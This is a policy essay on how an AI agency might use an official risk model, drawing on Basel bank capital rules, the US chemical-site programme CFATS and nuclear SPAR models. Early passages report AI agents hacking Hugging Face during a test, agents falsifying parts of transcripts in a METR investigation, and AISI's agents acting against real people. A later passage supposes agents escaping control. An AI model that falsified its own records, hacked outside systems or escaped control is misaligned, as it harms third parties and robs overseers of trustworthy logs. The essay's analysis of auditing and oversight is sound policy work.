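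Outsiders may also keep quiet about problems they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks, so he has both experience with the problem and a stake in it. An agency that wanted to use incident counts would need to give researchers legal protection and somewhere to send reports.

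Even complete logs can be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Developers should therefore keep official records where the models being examined cannot alter them.

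Government testers need the same scrutiny. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own agents acted against real people. AISI resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. An agency that requires developers to report incidents during testing should also publish reports of its own incidents.

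### What no developer can know

An auditor can check a developer's logs, access rules and compute records, but no company has records of how many people want to attack hospitals, what they intend to do, or how well the hospitals could defend themselves.

The public body therefore has to estimate them, using evidence from the police, intelligence agencies, insurers and likely victims. This will be difficult because, as Murray and colleagues note, there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. Developers can help by reporting the attempts they block, but they often can't tell a criminal from a curious student, and they don't see the people who gave up and used another company's model.

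Those people matter for the national total. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one has strong safeguards and the other has almost none. All 100 groups may use the second. The agency should still give the first developer credit when deciding whether its model passes the trigger, because that model adds little damage. But the agency shouldn't subtract the same credit from its estimate of total crime, since the criminals have only switched models.

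### Outside audits and private records

Much of the evidence for these inputs is confidential. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier developers. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so an agency that adopted an official model now would have to accept some risk that a determined developer could deceive its auditors.

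To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive records on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, and regulators could sometimes see the full version.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows roughly how far voluntary access goes. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on the premises. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse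 it, and those agents were often unreliable.

METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions and reports that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those METR noted. But it acknowledges that in some drafting and redaction decisions it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. An official auditor with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry about being invited back. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors also conclude that California will have to strengthen its system for assessing AI models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

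Customers' privacy also limits what an auditor can check, because logs of misuse contain private conversations. For most of the inputs in the first table, an auditor needs only totals. The developer could run the auditor's search on its own servers and release the counts, along with a small random sample of conversations, with names removed, to check that the search works. Identity checks are harder to reconcile with privacy. They make the access figures more reliable, but they also create a record of who asked an AI model about what, which thieves or a future government could misuse. An agency could reduce this risk by requiring identity checks only for the most dangerous abilities and setting a date for deleting the records.

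## What bank regulators learned from standard formulas and banks' own models

Auditors can check what a developer reports, but somebody still has to turn the reports into a risk figure. Bank regulators have tried two approaches, setting official figures for some banks and letting others use their own estimates. They also have records of how the loans turned out. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international standards, and each country then writes them into its own law.

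### Risk-weighted assets

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators want banks with riskier assets to have more capital, so they multiply each asset by a risk weight, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and require capital of at least 8 per cent of that total, plus buffers.

In the standardised approach, the regulator fixes the weights. The bank in this example is invented, but the weights come from the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*.

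| Asset | Amount | Official weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a government rated AA | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks rated A | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Loans to companies rated A | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Loans to large unrated companies | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 630 |

The bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of 630, or about 50. If it has 63, its capital ratio is 10 per cent. If it then sells its government bonds and lends the money to unrated companies, its total assets stay at 1,000, but its risk-weighted assets rise to 830 and its capital ratio falls to 7.6 per cent, below the minimum.

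The ratings come from outside agencies, but the bank has to check them. The bank must use a higher weight if it finds that a company or another bank is riskier than its rating implies, but it may never use a lower one.

### Banks' estimates in an official formula

Since 2007, banks with a supervisor's permission have been able to use the internal ratings-based approach instead. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (*PD*), the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. For a loan to a company, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* then sets the capital required per unit lent:

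*K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × m*

*LGD*, or loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. *R* measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and the regulator sets it at almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12 × exp(−50 × *PD*). The last term, *m*, adjusts for the loan's length. It equals (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × *b*), where *M* is the length in years and *b* is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)². Multiplying *K* by 12.5 gives the risk weight, because 12.5 times 8 per cent is 1.

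The formula converts the default rate of an average year into the rate for a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse. It then subtracts the average rate, because banks cover expected losses separately. Suppose a borrower has a *PD* of 1 per cent, the bank would lose 45 per cent of the loan in a default, and the loan runs for two and a half years. Then *R* is 0.19 and the bad-year default rate is 14 per cent, so a loan of 100 needs capital of 7.4. If the bank had estimated a *PD* of 0.5 per cent, the same loan would need capital of 5.6.

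This approach combines an official model with an internal one. The regulator writes the formula, decides how bad a year the bank must survive and sets the correlation. The BIS standards also list a minimum *PD* of 0.05 per cent for all borrowers except governments. Under the foundation version, the regulator supplies the loss given default as well. Under the advanced version, the bank estimates that too, along with how much the borrower will owe when it defaults.

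The rules for market risk, the risk of losses on shares, bonds and other traded assets, include a method that is closer to an official risk model for AI. Banks supply sensitivities, which measure how much they would gain or lose if a price moved slightly, and regulators fix everything else. Suppose a bank would lose 1 if company A's shares fell by 1 per cent, and 1 if company B's did. If the official weights assume falls of 30 and 40 per cent, the weighted losses are 30 and 40. With an official correlation of 0.25, the charge is

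*√(30² + 40² + 2 × 0.25 × 30 × 40) = 56*

The bank doesn't have to set aside the full 70, because the two shares will probably not fall that far together. Correlations can change in a crisis, so banks repeat the calculation with higher and lower ones and use the largest result. The full method has separate charges for options, defaults and unusual contracts, as the consultancy Management Solutions explained in 2016.

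| Method | What the firm supplies | What the regulator fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised credit risk | Size and type of each asset, outside ratings | Risk weights |
| Foundation internal ratings | Probability of default | Formula, correlation, loss given default |
| Advanced internal ratings | Probability of default, loss given default, amount owed at default | Formula, correlation |
| Market-risk sensitivities | Sensitivity to each price | Weights, correlations |
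| Official risk model for AI | Test scores and other checkable measurements | Pathways, conversions, harm parameters |

A supervisor can check a sensitivity fairly easily by valuing the same contract at two prices, but nobody can check a probability of default, which is a forecast, for a single borrower. The evidence against banks' internal models is mostly about forecasts of this kind, which developers would not supply under the official design.

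### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

Two banks can report different risk weights because their loans differ or because their models do. To separate these causes, the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same set of governments, banks and companies. The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports the results, along with supervisory data from more than 100 banks.

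Most of the variation in actual risk weights came from real differences in what banks owned, as the rules intended. In the exercise with the same borrowers, the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky each one was. The choice of model could move a capital ratio of 10 per cent by up to two percentage points in either direction, so two banks with the same loans and capital could have reported ratios of 8 and 12 per cent. These were the extremes, and 22 of the 32 banks were within one point of the benchmark, according to Arnal and Lannoo's *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), an analysis for the Brussels think tank CEPS.

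Developers could all agree that one AI model is more dangerous than another and still disagree about whether either is over the limit, so agreement on ranking is not enough for a trigger.

The banks' estimates varied most for governments and least for companies. The Basel Committee suggests that the estimates differ partly because these borrowers rarely default, which leaves banks with little data. This suggests that internal models of AI catastrophes would also produce inconsistent estimates, since they would have much less data to draw on.

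An AI agency could run the same kind of exercise before it had the power to impose an official model. It could send every developer the same invented set of test results and safeguards and ask each to estimate the added harm. If the answers were close, a common calculation would add little. If they differed tenfold, the agency would know that companies' published risk assessments can't be compared.

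### German loans, 2008–2012

The 2013 exercise could show that banks disagreed, but not which were right. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' estimates with actual defaults, using the German central bank's register of large loans. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose the internal approach. They moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not, and it reported a probability of default for both.

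For loans under the internal approach, banks reported an average *PD* of 1.8 per cent, while between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of the loans defaulted each year. For loans still under fixed weights, the average estimate was 2.6 per cent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 per cent defaulted each year. The financial crisis can't fully explain the gap under the internal approach, because the same banks' estimates were not too low where they did not affect capital. The gap also lasted through the recovery.

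Behn and colleagues then looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, one using the internal approach for the loan and the other still using fixed weights. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower at the bank using the internal approach, where it determined the capital requirement. Among loans under the internal approach, banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year.

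The understatement was largest for the loans that looked safest.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate ÷ reported | Capital per 100 of unsecured loan, as reported | Capital at actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Some of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest, because sorting loans by estimated default rate puts those that banks underestimated by chance into the lowest group. But the highest group should then contain overestimates, and the estimates there were also too low. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

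Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when a set of loans moved to the internal approach, so the banks probably did not just enter lower numbers. The understatement was worse for new loans, where a supervisor would find it harder to spot. Banks charged an average of 8.8 per cent on loans under the internal approach and 7.9 per cent on the others, which suggests that they knew more than they reported, although Behn and colleagues could calculate rates for only a small part of the sample.

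Behn and colleagues can't rule out a more innocent explanation for some of the gap. A borrower will often get the best offer from the bank whose model is most optimistic about it, so the loans a bank makes are disproportionately those whose risk its model underestimated. Something similar could happen with AI if a developer trained several versions of a model and released the one with the lowest official risk score. Even if every measurement were honest, the released version would tend to be more dangerous than its score implied.

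Behn and colleagues also doubt that supervisors would solve the problem by writing the models themselves. They expect the estimates would be less biased, but banks would still change their behaviour in response to the rules, making any model less accurate. Supervisors had, after all, approved the models behind the estimates for loans under the internal approach. This is a serious warning for an official risk model, but the study could not test it because no bank in the sample used a supervisor's estimates of default. The nearest evidence points the other way, since the mismatch between risk weights and actual losses was worse under the advanced approach, where banks set more of the figures, than under the foundation approach.

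Supervisors did not see the interest rates, which might have alerted them. An AI agency could copy the study's method by comparing the figures a developer submits with those it produces for other purposes, such as the scores it advertises to customers or the risks it describes to insurers. If the developer advertises a much higher score on a hacking test than the one it submits to the agency, an auditor should ask why.

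### Ten years of repairs

European regulators let banks keep using their own models but tried to fix them. From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the models of the banks it supervises and made more than 5,000 findings. The review raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent for the models reviewed. The European Banking Authority (EBA) wrote common rules on what counts as a default and how to estimate its probability.

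The estimates have improved. EBA (2026) found that at the end of 2024, banks' average probabilities of default were higher than the default rates of the previous ten years for every type of loan it examined. That decade was fairly mild for European borrowers, so this is not a hard test. Banks' estimates also differ less than they did. In 2015, 95 per cent of banks had average estimates for companies within a range of 3.5 percentage points, and by 2025 the range had narrowed to 2.5.

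But in several types of lending, supervisors still typically consider 10 to 13 per cent of the estimates too low without good reason. They rarely find more than 5 per cent too high. Banks with similar default records also still report quite different probabilities of default. Regulators had expected banks to finish most of the repairs by January 2022, but some banks will finish only this year.

Detailed rules and close supervision can therefore make firms' own estimates more reliable, but this took about ten years and a lot of data on defaults. An AI regulator would have much less data, and the models it supervised would change several times a year.

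### Why regulators dropped models of operational risk

Operational risk covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and other mishaps. From 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate it. They had to estimate a yearly loss so large that only one year in 1,000 would be worse. A bank might have only five years of its own records, so it supplemented them with other banks' losses and experts' judgements about imagined scenarios.

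Small changes in how a bank built its model could greatly alter the result. The Basel Committee concluded in 2016 that the models were too complex and banks' practices too varied for anyone to compare their capital requirements, and it later abolished the approach. Banks now use an official formula based mainly on their income from different kinds of business.

The formula gives comparable results by leaving out most of what causes the risk. The global standard lets regulators adjust the requirement for a bank's past losses, but the EU has chosen not to, and the United States proposes not to either. Under this approach, two banks with the same income from the same kinds of business face the same basic requirement, even if one has lost ten times as much to fraud. A bank that improves its controls gets no reduction unless its supervisor takes account of the improvement in a separate review.

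Operational risk is the banking risk most like AI catastrophe, because the worst losses are rare, people cause many of them, and estimates depend heavily on expert scenarios. When regulators gave up on banks' models of it, they replaced them with a measure of the bank's size rather than a better model of fraud or computer failure. A similar rule for AI might base required safeguards on a developer's revenue, which would have the same strengths and weaknesses as a compute threshold.

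### What fixed weights cost

Regulators allowed internal models because fixed weights had caused problems. The first Basel accord, in 1988, had only five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent. A loan of 100 to almost any company needed capital of 8, whether the company was thriving or close to collapse. Suppose a safe loan earns 1 a year after expected losses and a risky one earns 2. The risky loan gives shareholders twice the return on the same capital, so the rule encouraged banks to choose the riskiest borrowers within each class. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm lowers its capital requirement, or raises its return, without a matching change in risk.

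Securitisation gave banks a more profitable way to reduce their capital requirements while keeping most of the risk. A bank with loans of 100 sells them to a separate company, which pays for them by issuing bonds. The bank agrees to absorb the first 3 of any losses, and investors bear the rest. Even if the rules require capital for the whole 3, the bank's requirement falls from 8 to 3. If losses almost never exceed 3, the bank has kept nearly all of the risk.

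Low weights on highly rated bonds then encouraged banks to buy the bonds created in these deals. Under the 1988 accord, mortgages had a weight of 50 per cent, so a bank needed 4 of capital for every 100 of mortgages. In 2001, American regulators set a weight of 20 per cent for securitised bonds with either of the two highest ratings. If banks bought back 90 of the 100 as bonds rated AAA, they needed only 1.4 of capital for them. The underlying mortgages were the same, but the rating was supposed to reflect the bonds' lower risk. Many of these bonds lost much of their value from 2007, and the banks that owned them had little capital to absorb the losses. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that the low weights helped make mortgage bonds a danger to the whole system by making them so attractive to banks.

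Official weights can also reflect what governments want. The Basel standard lets a country apply a lower weight to its own debt in its own currency, whatever the country's credit rating. EU rules gave Greek government bonds a weight of zero, and in 2012 Greece cut the face value of the bonds held by private investors by more than half. An AI agency could face similar pressure to assign a low risk to a pathway if a higher estimate would restrict a national champion or a model that the armed forces use.

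Internal models did correct some of this. In the German data, models under the internal approach were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, and banks that adopted it expanded their lending most to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had hoped. But the models also underestimated defaults most on those loans. The approach also favoured large banks, because only they could afford to run it, and they increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to smaller banks. If an AI agency let developers substitute their own risk models for the official one, the largest companies would probably benefit most.

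### The output floor

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on a compromise called the output floor. Banks may still use approved internal models, but they have to calculate the standardised figure as well:

*risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled assets) and (0.725 × standardised assets)*

If a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 60 and the standardised approach gives 100, the bank has to use the floor of 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it needs capital of 5.8, compared with 4.8 under its own models and 8 under the standardised approach. If its models gave 80, the floor would make no difference.

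The idea is older than the 2017 agreement. When internal models were new, BIS published temporary floors that started at 95 per cent of the requirement under the 1988 accord and fell to 80 per cent. Regulators evidently expected some estimates to be too low.

A floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model without anyone having to prove the model wrong, which is useful when proof takes years. But it brings back the faults of fixed weights for any bank that reaches it. Suppose the bank above replaces some safe companies with risky ones in the same standardised class, and its modelled assets rise from 60 to 70. Its requirement doesn't change, because the floor is still 72.5.

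An AI agency could use a floor if it wanted to let developers argue for lower figures. In the earlier invented example, the official model estimates $140 million of added damage and the trigger is $100 million. With a floor of 72.5 per cent, the developer's own evidence could lower the figure only to $101.5 million, so it would have to add safeguards however good that evidence was. If the official figure were $130 million, the floor would be about $94 million, and strong evidence could bring the figure below the trigger. The percentage therefore has to depend on how far wrong the official figure could be. SaferAI's estimates for a single kind of attack spanned a factor of 200, far too wide a range for a 72.5 per cent floor to make sense.

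### The 2026 debate

On March 19, 2026, American regulators proposed that the largest banks, generally those with at least $700 billion in assets or a lot of business abroad, stop using internal models for credit risk. According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the American, British and European rules, these banks would instead use a more detailed set of standardised weights. They could still use internal models for market risk. The proposal has no output floor, but this would make little difference for credit risk because banks would have no modelled figure to limit.

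The whole American package would lower the largest banks' requirements for their highest-quality capital by about 4.8 per cent, but the reduction comes from changes to stress tests and to the surcharge for the biggest banks. The change in risk weights alone would raise requirements by about 1.4 per cent. Regulators can therefore take models away from firms without making the rules much stricter or looser.

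For market risk, however, Arnal and Lannoo note that in some cases a bank could use the standardised figure when it is lower than the modelled one. If the model gave 120 and the standard formula 100, the bank could use 100. A firm that can choose between two calculations will choose the lower, so the official figure would act as a ceiling on the requirement instead of a floor.

The EU is keeping internal models and introducing the floor in steps. The floor is 55 per cent this year and will reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. It would first affect the bank with modelled assets of 60 and standardised assets of 100 in 2028. The European Commission has asked in a consultation whether the percentage should be higher, lower or more sensitive to risk. The European Banking Federation, an industry group, wants to extend the temporary exceptions and, less urgently, to lower the percentage. Banking supervision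 leaders at the European Central Bank have warned against cutting capital requirements to make banks more competitive.

Arnal and Lannoo defend the floor. They argue that full implementation would require little extra capital across the sector, although it would affect some banks that rely heavily on models more, and that there is no evidence that capital rules have held back lending in the euro area. They also worry that many small exceptions, each reasonable, will gradually weaken the floor.

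Under an exception that lasts until the end of 2032, and possibly 2036, EU banks calculating the floor can give some unrated companies a weight of 65 per cent instead of 100 if the bank's own estimate of their probability of default is no more than 0.5 per cent. For loans of 100 to such companies, the contribution to the floor drops from 72.5 to about 47. The standardised figure is supposed to be independent of the bank's models, but here it depends on the kind of estimate that German banks understated most. An AI agency would have to keep developers' own estimates out of any official figure it used to check them.

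### What a record of defaults makes possible

A bank with 10,000 loans and an estimated probability of default of 1 per cent expects about 100 defaults a year. If defaults were independent, the number would rarely be above 120, so 200 would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. Supervisors can eventually find out whether the estimate was accurate, but they need several years of data because defaults tend to cluster in recessions.

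Nobody can do this for a catastrophe with an estimated yearly probability of 0.3 per cent. If the true figure were 0.9 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would still be 91 per cent. If a developer understated such a risk by a factor of three, as German banks did for many of their safer loans, the record would almost certainly not reveal it. This is a strong reason not to let developers supply the probabilities. The Basel Committee reached a similar view about parts of banking where data are scarce. Its 2017 reforms ended the advanced approach for loans to large companies and other banks, and all use of internal credit models for shares.

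The same lack of data weakens an official model. Public bodies set the weights for mortgage bonds and Greek debt, which proved too low only after enormous losses. An official conversion for AI-enabled epidemics could be just as wrong, because an agency would have no better record of outcomes than the developers do.

The problem is less severe for common crimes such as invoice fraud and ransomware, which happen often enough for an agency to compare its estimates with reported losses, much as bank supervisors compare estimates with defaults. Victims report crimes less reliably than banks record missed payments, but an agency could still reasonably start with official figures for these crimes and later let developers replace some of them. It would have no comparable evidence to justify that change for rare catastrophes.

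## One shared error or many separate ones

Even if official estimates of rare catastrophes are no more accurate than developers' own, a shared official risk model would prevent the most optimistic developer from determining how soon a dangerous AI model comes out. But a mistake in the official risk model would affect every developer at once.

### The lowest of five estimates

Suppose five developers train equally dangerous AI models and each makes an unbiased estimate of the risk. Their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 in natural logs, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. A developer may release its model if its own estimate is below the limit.

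The developer with the lowest estimate will tend to move first. The smallest of five draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.16 below the mean, so the typical lowest estimate is

*exp(−1.16) ≈ 0.31*

or 31 per cent of the true risk. Nobody has shaded a figure or made an unusual mistake. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize usually wins it. With twelve developers, the typical lowest estimate is 20 per cent of the true risk. If the standard deviation is 1.6 instead of 1, the figure for five developers is 16 per cent. The effect is therefore strongest where the evidence is poorest.

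If some of the models are safer than others, the low estimate partly reflects a lower true risk. If the true risks vary as much as the errors do, the model with the lowest estimate is usually safer than average, but its estimate is still only about 44 per cent of its true risk.

In the earlier invented example, the true added damage is $140 million a year and the trigger is $100 million. An unbiased estimate with this much error falls below the trigger 37 per cent of the time. The table assumes the official model is equally unreliable.

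| | Five separate models | One official model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead | 90% | 37% |
| Chance that all five wrongly go ahead | 0.7% | 37% |
| Average number that wrongly go ahead | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The average number of releases is the same under both arrangements, so the choice depends on how harm grows with that number. If criminals need only one capable AI model, the first release does most of the damage, and separate risk models are much worse. If each release adds its own harm, as when every company's AI agents might escape its control, both arrangements cause the same harm on average. The official risk model is then at a disadvantage because its failures all happen together.

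### How wrong the official model can be

For harms where the first release matters most, the official model keeps its advantage until it understates risk as badly as the lowest of the developers' estimates. With five developers, that point is roughly

*break-even understatement = exp(1.16 × σ × √(1 − ρ)) ÷ (1 − c)*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of each developer's error in natural logs, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and *c* is the share by which developers cut their estimates out of self-interest. The correlation matters because the shared part of the error moves all five estimates together. Only the rest separates the lowest from the others.

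The next table uses a standard deviation of 1. Its last column assumes a cut of 25 per cent, about the difference that Behn and colleagues found between German banks' estimates for the same borrower.

| Correlation between developers' errors | Typical lowest estimate, as a share of true risk | Break-even understatement | Break-even with a 25% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
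| 0.5 | 44% | 2.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.8 | 59% | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 100% | none | 1.3 times |

An official model that understated risk by half would therefore do better than five developers whose errors were independent, but worse than five whose errors had a correlation of 0.8, unless those five also skewed their figures in their own favor. High correlations are plausible, since developers read the same papers, use many of the same tests and would consult the same few experts. They would weaken both the case for an official model and the argument that the diversity of separate risk models protects the public.

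The calculation compares typical errors, so it is only a rough guide. It also doesn't apply where each release adds its own harm. In that case, the official model is better only if its bias is smaller than the average developer's.

Diversity is more useful when somebody combines the estimates. If five log estimates each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45 if they are independent, or 0.77 if the correlation between them is 0.5. But developers get this benefit only if they all have to act on the average, which would make it an official figure built from internal models.

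### How the US government ranked chemical sites

The United States has tried a common model for the risk of deliberate attacks. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Sites had to report if they held more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which terrorists might steal for a weapon. The department used its own risk model to identify high-risk sites from these reports and sort them into four tiers, with stricter security standards for the higher tiers.

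GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the calculation. The risk score was supposed to combine three quantities:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat is the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. DHS had a separate model for each of three kinds of attack. In the first, terrorists released the chemical at the site, and the model estimated the risk to people nearby. In the second, they stole it and used it elsewhere in the most harmful way. In the third, they took it away and mixed it with water to make a toxic cloud in a medium-sized city.

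About 40,000 sites had reported by January 2013. DHS considered about 4,400 of them high-risk and had given 3,495 a final tier, with 117 in the highest and 1,932 in the lowest. About 90 per cent of the sites with a final tier had been given one because of the risk of theft.

This is close to the design of official risk models for AI, because companies reported physical facts and the government supplied the assumptions about attackers and harm. But it is only a partial test, because nobody recorded the results that the companies' own risk models would have produced.

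### An error that staff knew about for a year

DHS sent out its first final tier assignments in May 2009, according to testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Chemical Facilities Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2013). In May 2010, staff discovered that the computer model had put about 250 sites in the wrong tier. The Washington Times (2012), citing a congressional memo, reported that an official then made a "conscious decision" not to tell upper management. According to GAO, the division's managers learned of the problem in February 2011 from the contracting officials responsible for running the model. Rand Beers, the under secretary in charge, learned of it in June 2011, and the division corrected the model that month. The error may therefore have lasted about two years, and someone in the department knew about it for the last 13 months.

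The cause was wrong data about how chemicals would spread after a release. When DHS replaced the data, no site moved to a higher tier, according to a notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *More on CFATS Re-Tiering Letters* (2011). MTSA News (2012) lists 148 sites that moved to a lower tier, 99 that left the programme, 175 that kept their tier but got lower ratings for some chemicals, and 41 cases that were still unresolved. These 463 sites were about a tenth of those the programme covered. Some had probably already paid for security that the rules no longer required.

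The error affected only some sites because it was in one part of one of the three models. An AI agency could limit errors in the same way by keeping pathways separate. A wrong conversion for invoice fraud would then affect only invoice fraud, though a wrong figure for the number of criminal groups would still affect every pathway that used it. A common model also makes errors easier to fix. One correction fixed the tiers of about 250 sites, whereas if each company had made its own error, somebody would have had to find and fix them one company at a time.

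An official model is more likely to keep errors that understate risk than errors that overstate it, because a developer that has to pause will check the agency's arithmetic, while one that may go ahead has little reason to. Errors that understate risk are also more dangerous, so the agency needs staff whose job is to look for them.

In October 2012, DHS disclosed another defect. The model had left out population density for about 150 sites outside the continental United States, in places such as Alaska and Puerto Rico. DHS had to rerun the calculation to find out how much this shared error mattered. Officials eventually expected it to affect two sites without changing either one's tier, so a shared error can be almost harmless.

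### What GAO found missing

GAO's 2013 review found a more basic problem, which was that DHS had left out much of its own definition of risk.

The department counted deaths and injuries but not economic damage, although its rule covered both. It did not estimate threat for the 90 per cent of sites ranked for theft, and had no document explaining why. For the others, it used five-year-old threat data. DHS updated these data every year for another programme, but the officials running CFATS did not know that theirs were out of date.

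DHS used the same vulnerability value for every site. It asked companies about their guards, fences and computer security, but ignored the answers when it set the tiers, because nobody had verified them and companies tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so for sites ranked for theft, the three-part formula gave the same ranking as expected casualties alone. Suppose the chemicals at two sites could each kill 1,000 people, but thieves would succeed 5 per cent of the time at one and 50 per cent at the other. The sites would get the same score, even though the expected deaths per attempt are 50 at the first and 500 at the second.

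Ignoring unreliable answers was reasonable, but it left out a factor that greatly affected the risk. An AI agency that couldn't check developers' safeguards would face the same choice, so it needs auditors as well as a formula.

GAO recommended adding the missing elements and then commissioning an independent peer review to check the model's structure and arithmetic. DHS had already convened an expert panel, though not to validate the model formally. The panel finished in late 2013 and found more errors, including a formula that treated crowded areas as less threatened than sparsely populated ones. Raising the population in the calculation and checking whether the threat score rose would have caught that error.

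### Repair and expiry

The repair took years. In *Statement for the Record*, Spaulding (2012) told Congress that DHS would document its method, review it internally and then send it to outside experts. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) reported that the department's inspector general still called its response to the tiering errors ineffective. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) found that DHS was using unverified information from companies to rank sites for toxic releases, which could put sites in the wrong tier even if the formula were perfect.

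DHS eventually rebuilt the model. Its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Tiering Methodology* describes a new method that includes threat, vulnerability and consequence. The department tried it on a sample of 8,000 new submissions. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2017), 51 per cent moved between tiers, 5 per cent entered the programme and 5 per cent left. These percentages probably refer only to high-risk sites, because 51 per cent of 8,000 is more than the roughly 3,600 sites that the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* counted in early 2015. Some of the changes may also reflect new information from the companies. Even so, if a better model moved this many sites, the old ranking was probably wrong for many that the 2011 correction had not touched.

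In 2018, GAO found that DHS had strengthened its process for identifying high-risk sites, but recommended that it measure whether those sites were becoming less vulnerable. Congress had never made the programme permanent, and its authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. DHS could then no longer inspect sites or make them report their chemicals. The rebuilt model lost its regulatory force because of the expiry, not because anyone had shown that it was wrong. An AI law with an expiry date could lapse in the same way, and developers that had relied on the official model might have no internal one to use instead.

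### Two models of every reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses an arrangement between the two extremes. Reactor operators have detailed risk models of their own plants, and the NRC keeps a simpler one for each operating reactor, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model. The basic version covers how an initial fault, combined with failures by equipment or staff, could damage the reactor core. NRC analysts add up the estimated yearly frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. According to *The NRC's SPAR Models*, they use the results to judge, among other things, how serious an inspection finding or incident is.

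The NRC compares its results with the operators' and looks into the differences. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atomic Speedometers* likens an operator's model to a car's speedometer and the NRC's to a police radar gun.

Suppose an operator calculates a yearly chance of core damage of 1 in 100,000 and the NRC calculates 3 in 100,000. The operator assumes its crew would fail to restore backup power in time in 10 per cent of cases, and the NRC assumes 30 per cent. If every important accident sequence depends on that step, the differing assumptions explain the whole gap, and an inspector can check drill records to see which figure is more realistic. NRC staff told the agency's inspector general that actual differences come largely from assumptions about inputs and about what the analysis covers.

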